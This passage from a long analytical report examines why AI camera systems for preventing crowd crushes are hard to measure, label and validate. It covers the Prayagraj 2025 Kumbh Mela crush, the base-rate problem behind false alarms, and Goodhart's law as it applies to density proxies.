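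Density has the most entries, partly because investigators can estimate it from a single photograph, whereas velocity variance requires usable video and force requires a sensor or a model. The empty cells therefore do not show that density is a better predictor than the other quantities. The lead times are not comparable either, because Hillsborough's is measured from an unsafe density to a worsening crush, and Itaewon's from a caller's prediction to the first falls.

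### Why inquiries cannot show how often an alarm would be wrong

Governments set up inquiries after people die, but rarely when an equally dense crowd goes home safely. Because of this selection problem, the reports can show what share of disasters involved high density, but not how likely a dense crowd is to end in disaster.

Suppose investigators study ten disasters and find more than seven people per square metre in every one. If 90 other crowds also exceeded that density but ended safely, one in ten such crowds was fatal. If 9,990 did, one in 1,000 was. The ten reports would be identical in both cases, but an alarm set at seven people per square metre would be far more useful in the first.

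The same problem affects every other warning sign. Investigators search the hours before a disaster for anything unusual, and with enough video, calls and witnesses they will usually find something. To learn whether a sign is unusual, they would have to search just as hard through an evening without a disaster.

Taylor reports that packing on terraces frequently caused discomfort and sometimes fear, but usually the surge receded and the incident "passes unrecorded". Each safe ending also reassured supporters and police that such conditions were tolerable. The lack of records hid both the false alarms a monitor would have given and the near misses that could have warned the authorities.

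The 1988 semi-final at Hillsborough, between the same two clubs, offers an unusually close comparison with the disaster. Taylor cites evidence that the central pens were uncomfortably overcrowded then as well, but the police blocked the tunnel shortly before kick-off, and nobody died. Nicholson's method of marking heads would work on any sufficiently clear photograph of the 1988 crowd. If the pens held eight people per square metre that year too, density alone could not explain the difference between the two matches, and the flow through the tunnel would look like the better warning.

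## What camera systems measure in practice

After Hillsborough, engineers marked heads on photographs by hand to work out how full the pens had been. Camera systems do much the same job automatically and in real time. They compute the density shown on an operator's screen in several steps, each of which can lose information.

| Step | What the software produces | What it can lose or distort |
|---|---|---|
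| Find people | Positions of heads, or an estimated number of people per pixel | People behind others, under umbrellas or in the dark |
| Convert pixels to metres | Positions on the ground | Scale, especially far from the camera |
| Measure movement | Tracks of individuals, or the movement of patterns in the picture | Small movements, directions, who is who |
| Average | One value per zone and time interval | Local peaks and short shoves |
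| Compare with a limit | Alarm or no alarm | How fast the value is rising |
| Alert an operator | A message or a colour on a map | Time |

None of these steps measures contact force.

### Finding people in the picture

A head detector draws a box around each head it recognises. In distant or very dense views, where heads are only a few pixels wide, software often estimates a density map instead. The map assigns each pixel a small number, and adding these numbers over any part of the picture gives the estimated number of people there. The values are in people per pixel, not people per square metre.

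Tighter packing hides more of each person from a camera, so a detector is likely to miss most people where the crowd is densest. Suppose a camera eight metres above the ground films people 40 metres away who stand directly behind one another, 40 cm apart, with their heads 1.6 metres above the ground. The camera's line of sight drops by 16 cm per metre, so about 6 cm of each head shows above the one in front. If these people stood 80 cm apart, 13 cm of each head would show. At a distance of ten metres, the view is steep enough to show the whole head even at 40 cm spacing.

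Darkness makes heads blend into the background, and street lamps and phone screens leave bright patches. Rain leaves drops on the lens and brings out umbrellas, which hid many pilgrims at Mina. It also drives people under roofs, where a camera above the street cannot see them, as in Kolkata. Even in good weather, surveillance video is often poor. In *VelocityNet*, AlGhamdi, Alharbi and colleagues (2025) tagged nine of their 15 videos from the Holy Mosque in Mecca as low quality.

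### From pixels to square metres

A pixel covers more ground the farther that ground is from the camera. For a camera mounted eight metres up, a pixel showing the ground 40 metres away covers roughly 30 times the area of one showing the ground ten metres away. Software therefore needs a calibration that maps each pixel to a place on the ground.

A calibration for the ground gives wrong results if the software applies it to heads. The line from the camera through someone's head reaches the ground behind that person, so everyone seems to stand further away and further apart. If H is the height of the camera and h the height of the heads,

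measured density = true density × ((H − h) / H)².

| Height of the camera (m) | Reading for a true density of 6 people per m² |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 3.8 |
| 35, as at Mina | 5.5 |

The camera's angle does not affect this error. Installers can avoid it by calibrating for head height, but they also have to allow for slopes such as the alley in Itaewon. If wind or a maintenance worker later turns the camera slightly, the calibration will be wrong, but the software will keep producing plausible figures.

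### Measuring movement

Tracking software links each head to the nearest similar head in the next frame, so in a packed crowd it can easily mistake one person for a neighbour. Suppose it processes two frames a second and swaps two people who stand 40 cm apart. Both then seem to move at 0.8 metres per second. At six people per square metre, if one velocity in 100 is wrong in this way, the error adds about 0.04/s² to crowd pressure before smoothing, which is twice the threshold from Mina.

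Optical flow avoids swaps because it does not follow individuals. *VelocityNet*, a research prototype from the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority, combines it with head detection and averages the size of the movement over each head. It ignores direction, so two streams colliding at walking pace give the same values as one stream walking together.

Another problem is that one of the prototype's two perspective corrections gives results that vary with distance, though AlGhamdi and colleagues describe them as independent of it. The correction divides a head's movement by the area of the box around it. If someone walks at the same speed but twice as far from the camera, their head moves half as many pixels and the box shrinks to a quarter of its area, so the result doubles. Dividing by the width of the box would solve this.

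The software then sorts people's speeds into halt, slow, normal and fast, and scores each speed by how far it lies outside the normal range. If normal speeds run from 2 to 6 units, a speed of 9 scores +50 per cent and a speed of 1 scores −50 per cent. A motionless person scores −100 per cent whether they are trapped or praying.

AlGhamdi and colleagues train a separate model for dense scenes so that people who walk slowly in a crowd do not count as abnormal, which should prevent many false alarms. However, they define a dense scene as one in which severe congestion stops people from moving freely, so the model learns what is normal from crowds that may already be in difficulty. This kind of score measures how unusual a movement is, but a crush can develop from movement that looks ordinary for the place.

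Averaging over time adds a delay. If density rises by 0.7 people per square metre per minute, an average over the past five minutes lags by two and a half minutes and reads about 1.8 people per square metre too low. Designers can shorten the interval, but then each passing group may trigger an alarm.

### Why counting became the default

People counts are quick to label. An annotator clicks once on each head, so at one click per second, a picture of 500 people takes just over eight minutes. To train a density map, software replaces each click with a small hump of values that add up to one person, and the model learns to reproduce the humps. Labelling contact force would require sensors on people's bodies, and labelling danger requires a judgement that experts may disagree on.

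Count errors are also easy to score. The usual measure is the mean absolute error,

MAE = (1/M) Σ |estimated count − true count|,

where M is the number of pictures. Anyone can compare two programs by this figure, and it does not require a site plan or a calibrated camera.

An accurate total count can hide a serious error in one part of the picture. In an invented example, a camera covers 400 square metres in front of a stage. The software misses people in the packed front rows and mistakes bags and shadows for heads elsewhere.

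| Zone | Area (m²) | True count | Estimated count | True density | Estimated density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 40 | 320 | 200 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Middle | 160 | 480 | 540 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Back | 200 | 200 | 250 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Whole picture | 400 | 1,000 | 990 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The estimated total is wrong by only 1 per cent, but the estimated density at the front is 37.5 per cent too low, so an alarm set at six people per square metre would not go off.

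Researchers can use a stricter score, the grid average mean absolute error, which divides the picture into parts and adds up their errors so that an overcount in one part cannot cancel an undercount in another. Applied to the three zones, it would give an error of 230 people instead of ten. The parts usually have equal numbers of pixels, but those near the top of the picture may cover far more ground than those near the bottom. Zones of equal ground area would be better for a safety monitor. A buyer should ask how large the errors are in the densest zones, because accurate counts on thousands of half-empty scenes can keep the average error low even if the program miscounts dense crowds.

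### What position errors do to an alarm

Even if software finds everyone, it may get their positions wrong. Zhang and colleagues simulated satellite positioning on the Jamarat Bridge. They shifted the starting positions of between one and 10,240 people by a random error and then let them walk on. The typical error ranged from 0 to 10 metres. They ran each combination of number of people and typical error 1,000 times and recorded how often three alarms sounded.

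| Alarm | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd pressure | 0.04/s² | With a smoothing radius of 1 metre, 20 people were enough to trigger it almost every time |
| Force | 4,500 N | It sounded in about 45 per cent of runs with 40 people |
| Density | About 7 people per m² | With 320 people, it sounded in 8 to 32.7 per cent of runs, depending on the error |

The crowd-pressure result is a false alarm, because 20 people on a bridge 44 metres wide are in no danger of being crushed. The alarm occurred even though Zhang and colleagues had set the limit at twice the value at which turbulence began at Mina. A larger radius made this alarm less sensitive.

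Position errors usually spread a crowd out on the map, which lowers the measured density, but they can also put several people in the same place by chance and create a false peak. They changed the results most for medium-sized crowds, because very small crowds hardly ever triggered an alarm and very large ones almost always did, whatever the error.

The force results are the hardest to interpret. Zhang and colleagues calculated force as mass times acceleration, which leaves out opposing pushes that cancel. Even for the heaviest simulated person, at 100 kg, 4,500 newtons corresponds to an acceleration of 45 m/s², nine times the maximum they list for the simulation.

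Removing noise with a Kalman filter reduced the average error from 8.8 to 3.0 metres when the position data were poor, but increased it from 0.9 to 2.7 metres when they were good. The filter performed especially poorly when people suddenly changed speed or direction, which is when accuracy matters most for monitoring.

Independent position errors affect density estimates, on average, in the same way as a wider smoothing radius. Suppose the density is eight people per square metre within three metres of a point and two per square metre around that area. The Gaussian method with a radius of 1 metre gives almost exactly eight at the centre. If every position has a typical error of 5 metres, the average reading there falls to 3.8. An error of half a metre, which a well-calibrated camera can achieve, makes practically no difference. Cameras are therefore much better than phones for finding small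 dense patches.

### Seoul and the Hajj

After the crush in Itaewon, Seoul installed cameras whose software estimates the number of people per square metre and alerts the district, the city, the police and the fire service at the same time. Density is a sensible measure for a nightlife district with narrow alleys, and the joint alert addresses a weakness from the night of the crush, when warnings came in as separate phone calls. A quiet Halloween would not prove that the cameras work, because the authorities also send more police and restrict access to crowded streets.

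The Hajj shows how much camera placement matters. The Saudi authorities introduced automated counting at the Jamarat Bridge after the 2006 crush. In 2015 another crush occurred where two streets met on the way to the bridge. Zhang and colleagues cite a death toll of at least 2,177 pilgrims; the official Saudi figure was 769. Even an accurate count at the bridge cannot show that people have stopped moving at a junction several hundred metres away.

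### The Prayagraj crush of January 2025

The most important test of AI monitoring so far came at the Maha Kumbh Mela, a six-week Hindu festival in Prayagraj, northern India, where more than 400 million visits were expected. Before dawn on 29 January 2025, one of the main bathing days, a crush broke out near the confluence of the Ganges and the Yamuna. Officials reported at least 30 dead and more than 90 injured, while Context's *Did AI fail to prevent fatal stampede at India's Kumbh festival?* (2025) reported nearly 40 deaths.

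The organisers had advertised the Kumbh Mela as a digital festival. Gulf News' *India uses AI to stop stampedes at Kumbh Mela* quoted the claim that AI was helping to "avoid reaching that critical mass in sensitive places". Ten days before the crush, ThePrint described four control centres where staff monitored crowd density and the flow of pilgrims on screens.

Reports differ on how many cameras had AI software. Deccan Herald's *AI-based surveillance to boost safety of pilgrims at Kumbh Mela, say officials* puts it at about 250 of 2,750 cameras, and DW at over 300 of more than 2,700. Drishti IAS, a website for examination candidates, gives about 160 of the 1,800 cameras in the festival area itself. By any of these counts, roughly nine in ten cameras only supplied pictures for people to watch. The site covered 4,000 hectares, so 250 AI cameras spread evenly would each have had to monitor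 16 hectares, though the organisers presumably put them at the busiest places.

According to Deccan Herald, the system measured density per square metre at the bathing places, the number of people entering the grounds per minute and crowd build-up at important junctions. It issued alerts when values passed preset danger thresholds, for which officials gave no figures. According to Context, it also reported fires and people crossing barricades. Staff in the control centre interpreted colour-coded data on large screens and passed the information to radio teams, who relayed it to officers on the ground.

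These were reasonable quantities, and the system was far better equipped than the turnstile counter at Hillsborough.

An anonymous senior official told Context that the cameras had sent "timely alerts on crowd surge from every junction", but that there were too few police to prevent a jam. A police official, also anonymous, said that officers rushed to the confluence and that another crush then began across the river, where few officers were left to control it.

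There are several reasons to be cautious about this conclusion:

- Neither official gave the time, place or value of a single alert, so nobody can calculate the lead time from their statements. An alert may count as timely if it came an hour before the crush or two minutes before it.
- Alerts from every junction do not show which junction needs help. Helbing and colleagues had the same objection to density at Mina. With too few officers, a system that ranks places by urgency would have been more useful than one that flagged them all.
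- The people who made these statements were involved in running the event. No inquiry had tested their accounts when they spoke, within weeks of the crush.

Amit Kumar, the police officer in charge of the control centre, was less definite about how well the system had worked. He told Context that the AI was "also learning" and that the police would examine its mistakes after the festival. In February, he told Deccan Herald that they hoped to revise the thresholds. There would be less need to revise the thresholds if the alerts had come in time and at the right places, although the police may also have wanted fewer false alerts. If each of 250 cameras gives one false alert every four hours, a control room receives about one a minute.

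Kumar also said that pilgrims had broken through barriers that night. Police reported that the crowd trampled people who were waiting near the river, some of them asleep on the ground. A head detector could easily miss people lying under blankets in the dark. Density where they lay may also have been low until the barrier gave way. In that case, the best warning would have been the rising density behind the barrier, and an alert about the breach itself would have left only seconds to respond.

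The number of visitors added to the difficulties. Kumar said that the police had never expected such a large crowd. PUCL (2025), a report by the Indian civil-rights organisation People's Union for Civil Liberties, notes that the organisers had publicised the festival as the first of its kind in 144 years, without explaining the figure, and that this drew huge numbers of people. If planners base the number of police on too low a forecast, there may be too few officers to respond even to a correct alarm.

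After the crush, the authorities revised their procedures and made loudspeaker announcements more frequent and more forceful. Officials told Deccan Herald that the changes had worked. But crowds are smaller on ordinary days, so it is impossible to tell from the weeks that followed how much the new procedures helped. Announcements also carry a risk, since police in Kolkata later blamed one for a rush to the exit.

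To find out what failed at Prayagraj, investigators would need the system's log, with the time, place and value of each alert, and the positions of the police. If the log showed no alert near the confluence before the crush, the cameras or the thresholds would be at fault. If an alert came in time but no officers came, that would confirm the official's account. The log would also show how many other places had triggered alerts that night without anyone getting hurt.

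### Mumbai and Sabarimala in 2026

Indian authorities have continued to invest in similar systems. In June 2026, a member of Mumbai's city council proposed a pilot at five tourist and religious sites. The pilot would add AI to existing cameras to measure visitor numbers, crowd density and movement patterns (Parab-Pandit, *Mumbai Tourism*, 2026). At the end of the month, Pudhari News' *AI Monitoring* (2026) reported that the city had approved a pilot ahead of the Ganeshotsav festival.

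The council member expects the camera system to reduce the risk of crushes and to help the city provide toilets, drinking water and traffic management. The number of visitors per day is a good measure for planning these services, even with an error of 10 per cent. A safety alarm must measure the current density in the most crowded few square metres. Existing cameras may be unsuitable for this because installers often place them to show faces or traffic, at a height and angle that hide most people in a dense crowd.

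At Sabarimala, a hill temple in Kerala, the pilgrimage season began in mid-November. In June, Kerala Kaumudi's *AI system to manage Sabarimala crowd next season; three firms in fray* (2026) reported that three companies were competing to supply an AI system to manage the crowd. Madhyamam (2026) described plans for real-time monitoring and digital mapping, and Gulf News' *Sabarimala rolls out AI crowd control, digital reforms* announced AI-enabled control rooms. AI cameras were part of the crowd management by opening day, according to Hindustan Times' *Sabarimala temple to open for annual pilgrimage* (2026).

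In the following table, "not stated" means that these reports do not give the information.

| System | Quantity | Threshold | Response | Published evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prayagraj, 2025 | Density, entries per minute, build-up at junctions | Preset; figures not stated | Radio teams direct officers | Officials' statements to the press |
| Mumbai pilot, 2026 | Visitor numbers, density, movement patterns | Not stated | Crowd management and city services | Not stated |
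| Sabarimala, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Monitoring from control rooms | Not stated; the season is still under way |

Without a threshold, outsiders cannot judge whether an alarm would sound early enough. An authority could start from the figures the Allahabad High Court gave when it criticised crowd management in Mathura-Vrindavan, another pilgrimage area in the same state as Prayagraj. The court said that people begin to lose individual control at four to five per square metre and that six to seven can cause compressive asphyxia (ANI, *HC: Mathura Crowd Management Unscientific, Recommends Reforms*, 2026). These figures are close to those of Fruin and Oberhagemann. An authority that adopted them would still have to specify the area over which its cameras average density, since six people per square metre over a whole bathing place is far more alarming than the same density in one square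 metre of it.

Unlike those at Prayagraj, the authorities at Sabarimala can limit arrivals long before pilgrims reach the temple. Prokerala's *Extensive security network to be in place for Sabarimala pilgrimage season* (2026) describes plans to use a virtual queue more and to coordinate police at the temple with those at Pampa and Nilakkal, further down the route. If cameras at the temple show density rising, officers could hold pilgrims at Pampa or Nilakkal instead of trying to push through a packed crowd. They would need cameras there too, because the pilgrims they hold back will also form crowds.

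## What danger models are trained and scored against

At Prayagraj, people chose the thresholds that triggered alerts. Software can also learn from examples what a dangerous crowd looks like. For this it needs ground-truth labels, which are the answers a model should give for each clip of video. Training adjusts the model to reduce the gap between its outputs and the labels, often measured as

L = (1/N) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)²,

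where N is the number of clips, f(x_i) is the model's output for clip x_i, and y_i is the label, 1 for danger and 0 for safe. With enough examples, the best possible output is the average label of all clips that look alike. If annotators call 70 per cent of such clips dangerous, the best output is 0.7, whether or not anyone in them got hurt. The labels therefore determine the model's target quantity. A test against more labels of the same kind cannot reveal that the target is wrong.

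### Six kinds of label

| Label | What a perfect model would reproduce | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Head count | Number of visible people | Hidden people, floor area, force |
| Density class | The band of crowding that a person or rule assigned | Force, duration, differences within a band |
| Unusual motion | How far movement departs from what is usual there | Danger in ordinary-looking movement |
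| Observers' impressions | Whether annotators would be worried | Anything they cannot see, such as the load on a chest |
| Simulated force | The force that a simulation would calculate | Whatever the simulation gets wrong about bodies |
| Recorded injury | Whether people got hurt | Danger that staff averted; often the exact time and place |

Even head counts depend on how the frames are labelled. For *HAJJv2-CrowdCount* (2026), annotators counted the visible people in 167 frames from nine videos of the Hajj, with up to about 1,700 people in a frame. Under one of two labelling protocols, they started from a detector's output and added the people it had missed. This saves time, but annotators may overlook the same half-hidden people that the detector missed. The same annotator counted every frame twice, which catches slips but not a mistake repeated in both counts.

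Labels for unusual motion describe how people move. AlGhamdi and colleagues tagged their 15 videos from Mecca with words such as "halt", "slow" and "running", and none of the tags records harm.

Observers' impressions include the "Danger" and "Safe" labels from the fireworks festival and labels for pushing. *A Cloud-based Deep Learning Framework for Early Detection of Pushing* (2023) uses video of five entrance experiments in which social psychologists had classified every person in every frame as pushing or not pushing. At 25 frames a second, one minute of video with 100 people needs 150,000 labels. Unlike the festival annotators, the psychologists had a written definition, but *A Novel Voronoi-based Convolutional Neural Network Framework for Pushing Person Detection* (2023) warns that pushing often looks much like other behaviour.

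A model trained on labels from another field can learn to detect the wrong danger. *RiskCueBench* (2026), a video benchmark that tests whether AI models recognise early signs of accidents, includes protests. In one example, the signs of risk are throwing gestures, aggressive postures and raised batons, and the accident is a smoke device that disperses the crowd. In the harmless counterpart, people sing, dance and hold signs. A model that learned only this distinction would look for violence, as the police at Hillsborough did, and might rate a packed, singing crowd as safe.

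### Why injury labels are scarce

Injuries are closest to what a monitor should prevent, but there are few accidents to learn from. Feliciani and colleagues drew on a list of 281 crowd accidents between 1900 and 2019. Even if someone had filmed all of them from above, the footage would be a small training set for a video model.

The records also lack the data needed to train or score a model. The updated *List of crowd accidents from 1900 to 2024* includes only accidents with at least one death. It gives dates, places and casualties, using a fixed scheme to convert expressions such as "dozens" into numbers, but it has no video or sensor data. To label a clip, researchers would need to know when and where in the picture each person was injured. Many victims die standing up, so even good video may not show this.

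Lists of accidents are incomplete as well. In *How to Navigate Crowd Crushes History?*, Dubroca-Voisin (2023) merged six lists and found that each covered between 14 and 59 per cent of the total. Smaller and older crushes were especially likely to be missing. A model trained on the recorded cases would learn mostly from large, recent disasters, but a monitor should ideally detect a crush while it is still small.

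A more basic problem is that injuries depend on how staff respond. At the Hillsborough semi-final of 1988, the police blocked the tunnel and nobody died, so labelling by injuries would mark the overcrowded pens as safe. A model trained on enough such examples would learn to treat overcrowding at well-run events as harmless. To correct for this, the training data would have to record what the staff did and when.

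### When the label and the alarm share an input

Sometimes software produces the labels from the same measurements that the model later receives. Shah (2025), in *A Machine Learning Model for Crowd Density Classification in Hajj Video Frames*, trained a model to sort scenes into "moderate", "overcrowded" and "very dense", and to flash a red warning for "very dense" scenes. One of its inputs was edge density, which measures how many sharp boundaries between light and dark a part of the picture contains. Before training, software labelled everything with an edge density above 64.5 as "very dense".

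The model could get these labels right just by learning the rule that produced them. A high score would then be weak evidence that it can judge how crowded a scene is, let alone how dangerous, because umbrellas or a patterned floor can also raise edge density. Shah chose the value of 64.5 from the distribution of edge density in the data and did not compare it with people per square metre or with accidents.

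The model may also have learned to recognise the place. Most of the very dense scenes came from the area around the Kaaba, the shrine that pilgrims circle in Mecca, and Shah considers position within the picture a useful clue. A model that relied on position could fail when a crush formed somewhere unexpected.

The published scores are also inconsistent. Shah reports an accuracy of 87 per cent but an error rate of 2.14 per cent, from 94 errors in 4,382 cases. An accuracy of 87 per cent would mean about 570 errors.

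### A drone monitor for the 2034 World Cup

Saudi Arabia will host the football World Cup in 2034. In August 2026, AllGhayth, AlOtaibi and AlSubaie (2026), in *Validated Adaptation for Aerial Crowd Monitoring at Mass Gathering Scale*, presented a drone-based system intended for such events. Most of their work concerns counting people in poor pictures, but they also tested a danger alarm based on inward flux:

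Φ = −∮ D (v · n) dℓ.

Here D is the estimated density at the edge of a region, v is the movement there, estimated from optical flow, and n points outwards. The integral runs along the whole edge, so Φ measures net inflow. Net inflow gives earlier warning than density.

Two of the six scenes in the test contained danger episodes. In the first, the alarm was on during every frame labelled as dangerous (a recall of 1.00), but only 23 per cent of the frames that set it off had that label (a precision of 0.23). On average, it came on 4.4 seconds before the episode began. In the second scene, the alarm missed the danger.

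Some of the low precision comes from early warning, because a frame flagged before the episode starts counts as an error. If the episode lasted two seconds, a precision of 0.23 means the alarm was on for 8.7 seconds, 6.7 of them outside the episode. Of those 6.7 seconds, 4.4 could have been lead time. If the episode was longer, lead time would explain a smaller share of the error.

A lead time of 4.4 seconds is too short for a steward to act. The test could not have shown a lead time of several minutes, because each clip had 300 frames and lasted at most a minute, at the wider frame spacing of 200 milliseconds. Catching one episode out of two is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. AllGhayth and colleagues do not report how often the alarm sounded in the four scenes without danger.

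They also don't say who labelled the danger episodes or by what rule. Their video comes from DroneCrowd, a public dataset in which the original annotations trace people's positions over time. There are at least two ways to get from there to a danger label:

- Someone may have watched the clips and judged them. The label would then be an observer's impression, formed from the same pictures but without the flux formula.
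- Software may have calculated the label from the annotated positions, for example by marking times when many people entered a region. The alarm and the label would then measure nearly the same thing, one from estimated positions and the other from annotated ones. A good score would show that the software estimates inflow well, but not that inflow predicts harm.

It is unclear from the paper which of these happened. A limit in people per square metre was probably not used, because the system had no scale for converting pixels to metres. No clip is linked to an injury.

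Undercounting may also weaken the alarm. In scenes with more than 291 people, the improved counting model still missed 98 of them on average. Since Φ is proportional to the estimated density, a model that misses a third of the people at a region's edge also misses about a third of the inflow.

AllGhayth and colleagues recommend using the alarm only to direct operators' attention until they have calibrated it and tested it on more episodes. That is appropriately cautious, but a test with one success and one failure doesn't support their claim that the alarm already "ranks congestion onset reliably".

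### A thousand false alarms for each real one

Even a much better detector would struggle with the rarity of fatal crushes. Suppose that one in 100,000 dense episodes is fatal, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of fatal episodes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to calculate the share of alarms that are real:

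share = s π / (s π + q (1 − π)),

where π is the proportion of fatal episodes, s is the proportion of them that the detector catches and q is the proportion of safe episodes that it wrongly flags. With these figures, the share is about 0.1 per cent. The detector gives about 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

| Fatal episodes caught | Safe episodes flagged | False alarms per 100,000 episodes | False alarms per real alarm |
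|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 1,000 | 1,053 |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 100 | 105 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 100 | 167 |
| 95% | 0.001% | 1 | 1.05 |

Catching every fatal episode hardly improves the ratio, but flagging fewer safe ones improves it greatly. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) reached the same conclusion about software that detects network break-ins, calling the false alarm rate "the limiting factor".

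The false-alarm rate has to apply to a whole episode. If a monitor checks a crowd once a minute for three hours, and each check has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, it will raise at least one false alarm on 84 per cent of safe evenings.

People soon notice when most alarms are false. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, responding to about half the alarms when half were true. If control-room staff did the same with the detector above, they would respond to roughly one alarm in 1,000 and would almost certainly ignore the real one. This extrapolates far beyond the experiment, where at least a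 quarter of the alarms were true, and operators who can check a camera picture may do better.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from hospital patient monitors, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Staff came to ignore frequent false alerts and in some cases switched them off.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but it also misses more real cases, as in the fourth row of the table, and delays the remaining alarms. If density rises by 0.7 people per square metre per minute, raising the limit from five to six delays the alarm by 86 seconds. Designers often start with a low threshold to miss as few critical events as possible, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, and operators then have good reason to raise it. Operators notice the drop in false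 alarms on the first evening, but they may not notice the missed cases and later alarms for years because fatal crushes are so rare.

Whether 1,000 false alarms are too many depends on the response. Holding people at a distant gate for five minutes causes little disruption, but evacuating a festival causes a lot. The ratio of false to real alarms also falls if the alarm is meant to detect serious crushing in general. If 50 of the 100,000 episodes involve people fainting, falling in groups or struggling to breathe, the same detector gives about 21 false alarms for each real one.

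### A better test

Under its law for the Paris Olympics, France tested software that automatically analyses surveillance video. The users unanimously welcomed the technology, but the French Sénat found the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system or dropping it. To avoid such an outcome, organisers of a trial need to decide in advance what would count as success.

The safe examples should be as dense as the dangerous ones, or a model can score well just by recognising density. San Fermín is a good source because its crowd packs together every year and disperses safely. Chatagnon and colleagues describe another dataset of nearly 7,000 individual tracks from the 2022 Festival of Lights in Lyon. The crowd there reached only four people per square metre, so the dataset would test for false alarms in busy crowds but not in packed ones.

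Near misses and medical calls can supply the harmful examples that deaths are too rare to provide. Road safety researchers already work this way. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) includes near misses among its examples, and describes a dataset that labels the two seconds before a crash as dangerous and an earlier part of the same video as safe. At a concert, stewards could log the time and place whenever someone falls, faints or has to be lifted over the barrier. Medical staff would have to separate cases caused by compression from those caused by heat, alcohol or something else. Whoever assigns these labels should not see the monitor's readings, because the labels would then depend on the alarm.

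Designers should hold out whole events from training and use them for testing. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so if some go into training and others into the test, a model can score well by memorizing the scene. Holding out the footage from every camera at an event prevents this, and holding out a whole venue is stricter. Designers must also fix the threshold before they see the test events.

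*PaSBench-Video* (2026) shows how to score the timing of safety warnings. It tests models on videos from driving, healthcare, homes and factories. Of these, 481 show accidents, each marked with the frame where the risk begins and the frame where the accident happens. Another 259 are ordinary videos in which the model should give no warning. The model sees only the frames up to the present, as it would in use.

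But the mixture of videos makes precision misleading. If a detector caught 95 per cent of the accidents and flagged 1 per cent of the ordinary videos, more than 99 per cent of its alarms would be correct. In the fatal-crush example, only about 0.1 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A crowd test should therefore report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, then calculate the share of alarms that would be correct for a realistic proportion of harmful events.

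For crowds, an alarm should count as a success only if it leaves enough time to act:

t_injury − t_alarm ≥ t_check + t_act + t_relief.

The terms on the right are the time an operator needs to check the alarm, the time staff need to respond, and the time until their response reduces the danger. If these take one, two and three minutes, an alarm needs a lead time of at least six minutes, so one that comes 4.4 seconds before the injury counts as a miss. The test also needs an upper limit on lead time, such as an hour, or an alarm that never stops would get a perfect score.

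If a detector catches all 20 harmful events in a test, one can be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 86 per cent of similar events. If it raises no alarms at 300 safe events, one can be equally confident that it wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent. Venues could collect records of this many events within a few years by sharing their data. Showing that the false alarm rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 safe events without a false alarm.

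### Can simulation supply the missing labels?

A simulation can produce thousands of crushes without hurting anyone, and it gives the force on every person at every moment. *Prediction and Mitigation of Crush Conditions in Emergency Evacuations* (2008) proposed training a neural network on a simulation that calculates physical forces, so that the network could recognise crush conditions from people's movements alone.

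Harding, Gwynne and Amos (2010), in *An early warning method for crush*, tested whether mutual information between people's positions and directions could reveal a crush. They simulated 450 people leaving the Station nightclub in Rhode Island during the 2003 fire. The average force in the simulation peaked after about 65 seconds, which roughly matches the official investigation's finding that a crush formed at the main entrance between 71 and 102 seconds into the fire.

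The simulated forces remain unconfirmed because Harding and colleagues validated their simulation by comparing how quickly people left with the results of official simulations. A model can get this right even if its forces are wrong. They also used the average force on everyone in the building, which can hide a lethal load on a few people in a doorway. Mutual information fell for a time even in an ideal evacuation with every exit in use, because people still competed for the doors, so a simple alarm for falling values could have sounded there too.

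Simulations are least reliable for dense crowds, where labels are most needed. Chatagnon and colleagues write that there is no universal or agreed model of dense crowds, and that small changes in the settings of force-based models can produce very different results. For example, the repulsion and friction models of crowd turbulence could predict different loads on people's chests while producing movement that looks similar on camera.

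Learning from real video helps only partly, because a good match in movement cannot confirm the forces inside a model. *Learning Extremely High Density Crowds as Active Matters* (He, Yue and colleagues, 2025) combines equations for a compressible material with neural networks to model crowds of at least five people per square metre. The model learns how strongly people resist compression by matching its predicted movement to the optical flow in video. It forecast movement better than the existing methods adapted for comparison.

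Simulated crowds are still useful for finding faults in a monitor. Designers can hide heads, add position errors or block an exit, then check whether the alarm still works. They can also train a detector on crowds from several simulation models and test it on crowds from a model left out of training, which checks whether it has learned only the rules of one simulation. A detector that fails this test is unlikely to work on a real crowd, but one that passes may have learned a mistake that all the models share, such as treating people as discs that cannot fall.

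## How acting on a proxy can leave the hazard in place

A detector can recognise danger well and still become misleading once people act on its output. If stewards close a gate whenever the density reaches five people per square metre, the readings will stay below five. This doesn't prove the crowd is safer, because the people outside the gate may be packed more tightly than before.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them to control something, which became known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

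### Four ways a proxy can fail

Regressional failures come from measurement error. If a reading is the true value plus random noise, anyone who picks the most extreme reading also tends to pick a large error. Suppose 20 zones at a festival all hold four people per square metre, and the cameras have a typical error of 0.5. The lowest of the 20 readings will average about 3.1. If staff send new arrivals to the zone that looks emptiest, they will usually choose one that the software has undercounted.

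The damage depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model and finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution, but if extreme errors are common enough, the highest scores are associated with worse outcomes. Crowd cameras can produce such errors. For example, an umbrella in front of the lens may make a zone look empty when it holds seven people per square metre, and staff would then send more people into it.

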